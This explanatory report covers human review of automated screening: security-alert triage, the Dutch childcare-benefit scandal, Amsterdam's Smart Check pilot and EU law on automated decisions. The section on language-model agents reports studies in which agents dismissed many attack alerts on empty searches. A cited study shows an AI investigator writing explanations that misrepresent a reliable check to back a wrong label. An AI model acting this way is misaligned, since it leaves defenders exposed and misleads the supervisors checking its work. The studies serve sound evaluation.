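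Ghifiardi and Rachman think better-selected queues make analysts more consistent. When Analyst B and a fourth colleague reviewed alerts selected by an anomaly filter, they agreed moderately well and everything they escalated was a threat. But they found only 16% and 35% of the threats in that set, respectively. Ghifiardi and Rachman also describe the filter's selection as free of harmless alerts, but in their table only 38% of the selected alerts are threats. Unless this discrepancy is explained, the comparison is weak evidence for ranking.

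### When counting beats a trained model

Software can also rank alerts badly. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested a small language model trained for security work on 1.59 million alerts from six test networks. Grouping the alerts by machine, type and five-minute window produced 47,064 groups, of which 1,621 belonged to attacks. The test assumed that analysts could review a quarter of the groups each hour. The model's ranking placed 6.0% of the attack groups in the top quarter, while ranking groups by their number of alerts placed 42.4% there. A random quarter would have contained about 25%, so the model tended to rank attacks below harmless activity. Much larger models reached 8.1% at most.

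The models saw only each alert's type and a rough count, which gave just 181 distinct descriptions. They had no information about the user or what was normal on that machine. The data also favoured ranking alerts by count. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) examined part of the same dataset and found that two types made up 93% of the alerts: successful mail logins, all harmless, and web-server errors, all caused by attacks. An attacker who scans a website for weaknesses can set off thousands of errors, but one who logs in once with a stolen password would rank near the bottom of a queue sorted by count.

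The test may also understate what the models found, because a team needs only one alert from an attack to start investigating. One of the larger models kept just 7.8% of the attack groups, but these came from 30 of the 48 attack stages in the data. Still, a centre that bought the model without trying the simple count would not have known how much it was missing.

### Why more review can lower detection

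Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated a centre where software flags 98.4% of attacks and 14.3% of harmless events. If people review a share r of the alerts, then

detection = 0.984 × (r × 0.90 + 1 − r)

false alarms = 0.143 × (r × 0.05 + 1 − r)

The 0.90 and 0.05 are the shares of real and false alerts that a reviewer confirms. The term 1 − r stands for alerts that nobody reviews, all of which the software acts on by itself, for example by disconnecting a laptop. The simulation assumes that 2% of events are attacks, so 10,000 events would give these results:

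| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on (of 200) | Harmless events acted on (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 194 | 1,235 |
| 25% | 192 | 1,068 |
| 100% | 177 | 69 |

Full review prevents almost 1,170 wrong actions but causes 17 attacks to be missed, because reviewers wrongly reject a tenth of the real alerts they see. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm wrongly disconnecting a laptop does compared with missing an intruder.

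The result depends on what happens to unreviewed alerts. In many centres they wait until someone deletes them. Detection is then 0.984 × r × 0.90, where r is the share of alerts reviewed. It rises from about 11% at 12% review to 89% at full review, so more review is better. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that their finding depends on automatic action working every time. They also assume that analysts pick alerts at random. Reviewing the most doubtful ones would probably miss fewer attacks for the same effort.

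### People miss more when targets are rare

The simulated reviewer catches 90% of attacks however rare they are. Real people miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported it in *Nature* in 2005. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that when tools were rare, people could still tell them from clutter just as well but were much readier to answer "no".

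The effect extends beyond pictures. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, who trained 30 students to recognise malicious emails and then made 1%, 5% or 20% of their messages suspicious. They were testing whether an attacker could exploit the rarity of malicious emails. If an attacker can, a filter that blocks most malicious emails also makes the remaining ones easier to miss.

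The rate that matters for a reviewer is the queue's precision, the share of its cases that are real. The loose filter in the worked example at the start had a precision of 0.9%. If its reviewer missed 30% of real cases instead of the assumed 10%, right actions would fall from 810 to 630. Half the cases in the strict filter's queue were real, and a 7% miss rate would raise its right actions from 450 to 465. The loose filter's lead would shrink from 360 cases to 165. Wolfe's rates may not carry over exactly, because an analyst reads text and can look things up. But a reviewer's accuracy depends partly on the queue, and an organisation that loosens its threshold should expect that accuracy to drop.

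### Changing what analysts see

One remedy is to seed the queue with known positives, test items that look like real attacks. Airport X-ray machines already add a picture of a weapon to some bag scans and notify the screener afterwards. If a queue of 1,000 alerts contains 10 real attacks, adding 100 seeded ones would raise the share of positives from 1% to 10%. On Wolfe's figures, the miss rate would fall from 30% to 16%, while analysts would have 10% more alerts to review. Feedback on the seeded alerts is probably essential. Wolfe's group found in 2007 that short bursts of frequent targets with full feedback helped people stay alert through long stretches of rare ones, though several other attempts to correct the bias had failed.

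Seeding also measures recall. An analyst who catches 80 of 100 seeded attacks has a recall of about 80%, give or take 8 percentage points. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes a platform that runs such tests outside the live queue, using simulated "impossible travel" alarms, and reports promising results in distinguishing strong analysts from weak ones. Staging attacks on the network itself also tests the sensors and the filter. But staged attacks copy known methods, so a good result gives little assurance about new ones. Analysts who learn to recognise the test items will also score higher than their skill warrants.

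The evidence for grouping related alerts is better, though most of it comes from simulations. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, built a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. An attack there might begin with a stolen login, continue with a temporary password for internal systems and end with a program reading data it should not. Each step appears in a different log, and none is conclusive alone. Simple rules found 73% of attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. When Canale allowed only ten false positives a day, linking signals across connected people and machines raised recall from 62% to 81% for attacks that span several systems. The simulation assumes complete logs and perfect links between them. On real login records from a single source, Canale's software found staged attacks within the limit only once.

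Grouping makes each decision matter more, because an analyst who wrongly closes one group closes every alert in it. Groups in Mayoral-Vilches's data held 34 alerts on average.

Showing analysts the evidence before the score is meant to reduce automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which people relied less on bad advice when they had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Explanations sometimes made over-reliance worse, but helped when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. Deciding first takes more time, because the analyst has to form an opinion on every alert. A centre with thousands of alerts could hide the score on a random few and compare those decisions with the rest. It would have to test this itself, because *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) finds few studies of how such signals change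 what analysts escalate.

Requiring a reason for each dismissal helps only if somebody else can check the reason. A colleague can easily verify "approved maintenance" with a work order number, but not "looks harmless". Recorded reasons would also make old exceptions easier to delete, since a colleague could see that the maintenance ended two years ago. But a well-written reason can still be wrong. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) examined 307 cases in which an AI investigator adopted a wrong label that researchers had fed it through corrupted tools. In every case one reliable check pointed to the right answer, yet 88% of the AI's written explanations cited that check as support for the wrong answer. People may do better, but a supervisor who read only the AI's explanations would have approved nearly all of them.

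### Language models as first reviewers

Language-model agents, which can search logs and call other tools before answering, now do some of the work of first-tier analysts. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AI is fast becoming a mainstay in security operations centres. A manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) described how their worries had changed: "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Many practitioners in that study were willing to adopt the agents anyway, citing competitive pressure.

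*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents that investigate security alerts dismiss attacks. The study tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and let each agent search the surrounding logs. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

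The agents often treated an empty search as proof that an alert was harmless. One design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, and 30% when at least one search returned a record. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent investigates and reaches a verdict, another challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The system closes an alert only if it has positive evidence that the alert is harmless or has completed a sufficiently thorough search. With the same model, this system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people. Most of the gain seems to come from how the system collects evidence, because in a smaller test the investigating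 agent alone caught as many attacks as the full system.

The 3.1% covers mainly easy cases. All but five of the attack alerts came from noisy scans of websites. Of the other five, the system missed all three alerts about scans for open services and one of the two about an intruder gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, but the last kind is the most serious for a centre to miss. On a second network with more varied attacks, the system caught 19 of 20.

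Canale's simulation showed a similar risk in letting agents close alerts freely. A language model removed 90% of the false positives it saw, but also 31–44% of the attacks. Canale then added fixed rules that sent every alert with a high risk score straight to analysts and let the model close others only if it was at least 90% confident. With a newer model, Gemini 4, the complete system delivered 61% of attacks to analysts at 5.8 false positives a day, and the model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks left to it. On three new simulated networks, the model wrongly closed four attacks and the system delivered 57%. The system found only 17% of attacks of the kinds Canale had held back while tuning it.

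An agent can also be given a third option, which is to answer "uncertain" and leave the alert to a person. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) does this on the grounds that an unnecessary manual check does less harm than closing an alert about a real attack. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a trial in a working centre in which the agent never closes alerts. It gathers the evidence and drafts the report, and the analyst decides. This saves less time because a person handles every alert, and the analyst still has to look at the evidence rather than just approve the draft.

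### What the agents leave for people to check

If the centre with 24,000 alerts a day installed the three-agent system and got the same error rates as in the benchmark, the system would escalate about 1.2% of the harmless alerts, or roughly 280 a day, along with two real ones. People could review these in about 47 hours, compared with 4,000 hours for all the alerts. At the reported cost of 11 cents an alert, the agents would cost about $2,600 a day.

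Precision would fall from 95% in the benchmark to below 1% at this centre's base rate. The analysts' queue would be far shorter, but attacks in it would be about as rare as the tools in Wolfe's hardest condition. A human who missed 30% of those attacks would miss many more than the agents do.

The other job is to check the roughly 23,700 alerts that the agents close each day. At a 3.1% miss rate, these would include about one attack alert every two weeks, and at 40.4%, about one a day. Reviewers could hardly distinguish these rates by randomly sampling closed alerts, for the same reason elusion tests fail when real cases are rare.

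Across the five common designs, about 18% of the alerts that the agent dismissed after every search came back empty were real attacks, so analysts at a centre that uses such an agent should recheck those dismissals first. A team can also measure the miss rate directly by staging attacks that each raise an alert and counting how many the agent wrongly closes. A hundred staged attacks would be enough to tell an agent that misses 3% from one that misses 40%.

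## Welfare-fraud checks in the Netherlands

From 2013, software selected childcare-benefit applications for officials at the Dutch tax authority to check. The officials knew only that an application had scored high, not why, whereas a security analyst can usually see which rule raised an alert. Under the rules of the time, a small error in an application could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the resulting scandal in January 2021.

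### How the model chose applications

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high-income families to as much as 96% for low-income ones. About 583,000 households receive the benefit. The tax authority pays it in advance and works out the correct amount afterwards, which makes fraud easy. In one notorious case, a gang brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. Politicians had been pushing for tougher checks since 2011, and the case added to the pressure.

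The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the model and described how it worked in its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, which produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery. Every month the software gave each new or changed application a risk score between 0 and 1 and passed the 100 highest to officials. The tax authority also said that officials checked everything above 0.8 and then the highest scores below it. The two accounts are consistent if fewer than 100 applications a month scored above 0.8.

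The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. If it selected an application, it could withhold payment, and an official usually asked the parents for documents. If the documents were in order, the family received its money, including any missed payments. The director of the benefits division said the purpose was to catch errors early and spare families large repayments later.

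### The part nationality played

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Dutch citizens with a second nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities. On the May 2018 scorecard, one answer earned 8 points and the other −1. Foreigners presumably got the 8, since the director said that lacking Dutch citizenship raised the risk. This indicator alone could not produce a high score, and its row on the scorecard does not show how much the nine-point difference mattered compared with the other indicators.

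The finance minister later explained that staff had added the indicator because of what they had found in earlier checks. That is a poor reason, because a model built on past checks can carry their bias into future lists, as happened with stops in Los Angeles. The indicator dropped out of the model in October 2018, when retraining showed it no longer helped predict errors.

Nationality has some bearing on the benefit, because a foreign parent must live in the Netherlands lawfully to receive it. But the model could have tested for lawful residence directly, by checking whether an applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a municipality, or someone else with a valid residence permit. Because this less intrusive test was available, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the citizenship indicator unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls it racial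 profiling. The government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept because the scorecard gave points for it.

### What reviewers did not know

The tax authority told the regulator in writing that the official handling a case did not know why the system had selected it. Officials did know that every application from the model had scored high, so they had grounds for suspicion but no specific point to check. There is a reasonable argument for hiding the reasons, since a reviewer who knows what the software suspects may look only for that. Lawyers hide the software's decisions from their reviewers for a similar reason, but they mix flagged and discarded documents so that reviewers don't know which are which.

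Suppose the model selects a mother mainly because her nursery is 40 kilometres from her home. An official who knows this can ask one question and learn that she works next door to the nursery. Without that information, the official has to ask for the contract, the invoices and proof of every payment, and the more papers she sends, the more likely it is that one lacks a signature.

Because officials were not told why an application had been selected, they also could not notice when citizenship had contributed to its selection. They could not explain the selection to the parents, even if European law gave the parents a right to an explanation. Amnesty International reports that parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer.

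### Small errors and large debts

The tax authority could reclaim all the childcare benefits it had paid a family, and stop future ones, if the childcare contract lacked a signature or the parents paid their own share of the cost late or incompletely. For example, a low-income family with childcare costs of €15,000 a year received 96% of that, or €14,400, and had to pay €600 itself. If it paid €100 too little, it could have to repay the whole €14,400. A high-income family that made the same mistake would have to repay about €5,000, because it had received less in benefits.

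Officials could label parents as fraudsters for any error, however trivial. If the parents had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the tax authority automatically added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence". Nobody verified this second label, which barred parents from repaying in instalments. The authority also had to show that its fraud checks recovered enough money to cover their cost, which gave it a reason to reclaim money whether or not an accusation was true.

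Families fell into debt. Some lost their jobs or homes, and others suffered mental illness or divorce. A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Ongekend Onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), concluded that for years parents had stood no chance of proving their innocence. The cabinet resigned the following month. It admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate people with foreign or dual nationality.

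### How much the model contributed

The software seems to have been less central to the affair than journalists often suggest. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, for example, gives an algorithm "a leading role". At 100 applications a month, the model sent officials about 7,200 in six years. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, puts the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000 over six years. Even if every selected application had led to a false accusation, the model would account for only about a fifth of those parents. This is a rough limit, because officials may have checked more than 100 applications in some months.

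Officials started many investigations themselves. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to find organised fraud, mostly by looking into childcare organisations. An investigation might start with inconsistent timesheets from childminders. Officials then searched their databases, using nationality far more crudely than the model did. In 2014, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they retrieved data on every Ghanaian applicant, 6,074 people by the regulator's count. The alert concerned about 2% of them. Another search covered all 363 Bulgarian applicants in a seven-month period. Between May 2018 and February 2019, officials ran 213 searches in fraud cases and requested nationality data in every one.

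The repayment rules probably did the most damage, because under them any check that turned up a small fault could ruin a household. Without them, a family that the model or an official had wrongly picked out would have faced paperwork and a late payment. The model made foreigners more likely to be checked. Amnesty International wrote its report specifically about the model, yet describes it as "a small but important" aspect of the scandal.

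### Why responsibility was hard to place

Everyone involved could deny having chosen to impose the ruinous €14,400 debt on the low-income family. The people who ran the model could say that it only selected files and that an official made the decision. The official could say that the payment really was €100 short and that the rules left little room for leniency. Lawmakers could say that they had written a general rule and accused nobody. Each defence is partly true. Human review did not help much because the reviewer could decide whether there was an error but had little say over how much the family owed for it. Amnesty International also blames "rigid interpretations of laws", which implies that officials could have read the rules more mildly.

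Data protection law avoids part of this problem by making a named controller responsible for the processing, here the Minister of Finance. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the minister €2.75 million: €750,000 for storing the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, €1 million for the citizenship indicator and €1 million for using nationality in fraud searches. The minister accepted the findings. But the fines punished the misuse of data, and the regulator did not need to rule on the repayments that had ruined families.

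Missing and false information also made it harder to hold anyone responsible. In July 2017 the head of the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on applicants' dual nationality and did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The director of benefits corrected this only in April 2019. From 2013 officials had also ordered monthly counts of applicants by nationality. The employee concerned said he had deleted the counts to comply with privacy rules, but nobody can now establish what he did with them. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation of the tax authority, according to a newspaper report that Amnesty International cites.

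### Compensation in 2026

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), which reproduces the government's progress report, says that nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases are finished. Most of the remaining work is compensating parents for further damage. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most of these claims completes about 300 a month and would need to complete 675 a month to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. The finance ministry's online desk can make an offer in a month, a third of the time the foundation takes, but four in five parents prefer to tell their story to the foundation.

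In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, asked the government about a court ruling, published on 25 November 2026, that held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Some children had been placed in foster care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government will not reassess their files for now, although families had been counting on its promise to do so.

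The compensation scheme seems to have paid many parents who were not victims. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) relays an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose seven sources said the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. At €30,000 each, that is at least €600 million, which the ministry will not reclaim. Senior officials reportedly ignored internal warnings, and real victims waited longer for help. If the figure is right, the usual count of wrongly accused parents may also be too high, and the model's possible share of the harm would be larger than a fifth.

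### Amsterdam tries to build a fair filter

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019, hoping to show that a city could screen welfare applications without repeating such mistakes. Trouw, which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review, writes that the city wanted a fair and ethical model that would serve its residents.

In the existing process, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and find more real errors among them. The city expected it to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

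The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows how much each feature adds to a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in the training data. Investigators disagreed about what made a case "investigation worthy", and more than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The data also had the selective labels problem, because it came from past investigations and therefore had no labels for people who were never investigated.

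### Four ways to measure fairness

Lighthouse Reports had the city run tests on its own data and return the totals. For the original model they gave these results, with TP, FP and TN as defined at the start:

| Measure | Formula | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags among all applicants | FP / all | 13.7% | 17.7% |
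| Wrong flags among people with nothing to investigate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags among flagged people | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated foreigners worse by the first three measures but Dutch people worse by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden the groups equally.

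That choice leaves the groups unequal on other measures. The figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the others had nothing to investigate. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, the false-positive rate would have been 28% (15/53) for Dutch applicants and 37% (15/40) for the others. When groups differ in this way, no useful but imperfect model can satisfy every fairness measure at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore slightly overstates the trade-off when it concludes that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. The difference between the groups is also uncertain because it depends on investigators' judgments.

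### Before and after reweighting

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The original model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants with real problems and Western applicants without them, and more weight to non-Western applicants without problems and Western applicants with them.

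The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But wrong flags fell even more disproportionately on full-time parents than before, and the gap between them and other applicants in how often a flag was mistaken also grew. The city had not checked for bias against parents.

| | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
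|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model in tests | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check, and this time the people it flagged could be investigated. Caseworkers usually investigated about 7% of applications, which would have meant roughly 110 investigations. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers did, and the share of flags that proved justified barely changed.

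Accounts differ on how the city made the comparison. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If the second account is right, the city could compare Smart Check only with caseworkers' earlier results, when the applicants may have been different.

Smart Check probably flagged too many applicants because the training data had a high base rate, which made a threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If Smart Check flagged 30% of applicants, half of them wrongly, and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean about 132 wrongly flagged women and 108 men. Chance alone would produce a gap that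 large about one time in eight. With fewer flags, the evidence of bias would be even weaker.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. His team wanted another 12 months to test and refine it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he "would have found it very difficult to justify" a pilot with such bias. But the city's Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, gives September 2023 as the end date.

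### Whether the city should have tried

Supporters can point to how the city ran the project. The register lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide. The city published its plans, gave journalists the model, and stopped the project when the results disappointed. It estimates that the project cost about €535,000. The tests also gave the city a measurement of its caseworkers' bias, which few governments have. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that by stopping, the city went back to that biased process. The city promised a report on the human biases but has postponed it several times.

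Opponents think these tests did not address the main problem. The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had persuaded the city to drop age and other features, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could look fair to migrants and to women and still be unfair to migrant women.

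The pilot's size supports de Zwart's warning. Another 12 months would have brought about 6,400 applications, probably enough to show whether the gap between men and women was real. But for migrant women in a particular district, there might have been only a few wrong flags to count. The same difficulty applies to caseworkers, so it is a reason for caution about them too.

Groot Wassink had enough reason to stop Smart Check even without the evidence of bias, because it led to more investigations and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. The failure of one model with a badly set threshold does not show that every such filter must fail. The Dutch debate has nevertheless moved towards restriction. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) found discriminatory profiling in checks on student grants and called for strict regulation. In May 2026, according to a headline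 on NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* page, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

De Zwart suggested that the city build a filter to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied for it. Such a filter would also make mistakes, but the worst result of a wrong flag might be an unnecessary letter.

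## European law on when a score counts as the decision

Officials decided each case in the Dutch benefits scandal, but software had picked some of the families they reviewed. When a person signs a decision but relies on software to make it, European courts may have to settle whether it counts as automated. This matters because people have stronger rights against automated decisions than against human ones. An organisation can therefore escape some duties by having a person sign off on each result, even if that person never changes one.

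### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is the usual example. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. Even then, the person can normally give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

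The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A lender could pay a clerk to click "refuse" whenever a score is low, then argue that a human had decided. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that argument in guidelines finalised in 2018. They want a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision. This doesn't settle cases where one company calculates the score and another makes the decision.

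SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells its customers scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan. A woman whom court papers call OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

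In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held that a score can itself be the decision. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA had calculated the score automatically. The score also had to affect OQ significantly. The judges considered this condition met because the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency has already made an automated decision by producing it and needs one of the three exceptions.

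The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling does not define "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law commentary site, notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of what banks do. A court that heard evidence of frequent overrides could reach the opposite conclusion about the same score. On that reasoning, the Allegheny hotline's score would probably not count as the decision, because supervisors there regularly overrode it.

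It is also less clear how the ruling applies when one organisation both scores and decides, as the Dutch tax authority did. The gap that worried the judges is smaller there, because the organisation that must give the explanation also has the information. But the rest of their reasoning still applies, since they asked whether the score played "a determining role" and refused to treat it as only a preparatory step. In the United States, by contrast, DHS argued that ELITE's output was not "a principal basis" for enforcement because officers made further checks afterwards.

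Another question is whether selection for a check has a significant enough effect to count. A passenger may never notice that an official read their booking and took no further action. A Dutch parent whose application scored high could lose payments while officials investigated, which is a serious effect even if the officials later found nothing wrong.

### What the person can find out

In 2025 the CJEU ruled on what an explanation has to contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to cdbf.ch's commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*.

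The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the ruling, states that the explanation must enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it. The company therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because hardly anyone could use it. The judges suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell a customer that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. She could then check whether the company had the right date.

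A company can still object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, but it cannot settle that question itself. The law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains that the company must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

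Such an explanation would have helped the Dutch parents who asked which information was wrong and got no answer. However, a person has a right to it only if the decision counts as automated. If a human reviewer glances at a score and then refuses someone, that person may have to prove that the score decided the matter before she can learn how the score worked.

### How Europe screens air passengers

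Airlines keep a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, with details such as the itinerary, payment method, luggage and travel agency. Under the EU's PNR Directive, they send these records to a national Passenger Information Unit 24 to 48 hours before departure. The directive covers everyone on flights between the EU and other countries and allows member states to include flights within the EU.

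The unit's software compares each record with databases of wanted people and objects, and with criteria that staff have written in advance. In its review of the directive, the European Commission (2020) gives examples such as booking through an agency that traffickers are known to use, taking a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would choose, or packing luggage that does not fit the length of the trip. If the software flags a match, a member of staff has to confirm or discard it before the unit may pass the passenger's details to the police or another authority.

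The Commission published the share of passengers flagged by the software and the share left after this review. For a million passengers, the figures work out as follows:

| Per million passengers | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 2,500 (0.25%) | 5,900 (0.59%) |
| Discarded by reviewers | 2,100 | 4,800 |
| Passed to the authorities | 400 (0.04%) | 1,100 (0.11%) |
| Share of flagged passengers discarded | 84% | 81% |

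If the reviewers were right every time, about 19% of the software's matches in 2019 were correct. At ten minutes a match, they would have needed 983 hours to review the matches for each million passengers. If they had approved every match, the authorities would have received the details of 4,800 more people per million passengers, all of whom could have been questioned at the airport.

Some of the discarded matches must have been easy to rule out. The Commission mentions passengers who merely share a name with someone on a watch list, and a date of birth will often resolve those cases. Matches based on unusual routes are harder to judge, because a reviewer has to think of innocent reasons for an expensive detour.

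The Commission also does not give the share of the 1,100 people whom a reviewer thought worth passing on who turned out to have done anything. Nor can anyone calculate recall, since nobody reviewed the other 994,100 passengers. The Commission offers case studies instead. In one, the records showed that three children were travelling alone, and the person waiting for them abroad turned out to be a convicted sex offender. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, replied that it could not assess such cases without their details, and that they do not show in general that screening everyone is necessary. The objection is fair, because a system could produce a few successes at almost any failure rate.

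### Why the court insisted on human review

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the screening. In June 2022, the CJEU upheld the directive in case C-817/19 but interpreted it narrowly. The judges accepted that software working from unverified booking data will make many mistakes. They said "at least five out of six" matches in 2018 and 2019 were wrong, which is slightly too high for 2019, when the share was just over four in five according to the Commission's percentages.

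They concluded that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check. Without it, the screening would mostly have reported innocent people. The judges therefore set out what the check must involve:

- Staff review every match individually, and pass on a passenger only if something gives rise to reasonable suspicion.
- Each unit has objective criteria for the review, so that different reviewers treat similar passengers alike.
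- The unit documents the review as well as the automated processing, so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- The authorities that receive a match must prefer the reviewer's result to the software's, and may not act against anyone on the automated result alone.
- The unit, its data protection officer and the national regulator have enough staff and equipment to do their parts.

These conditions are far more specific than a rule that a human must be involved, but one is too much to expect of an individual reviewer. The judges want staff to exclude discriminatory results. Discrimination is rarely visible in a single case, so someone would have to analyse the documentation of many matches together.

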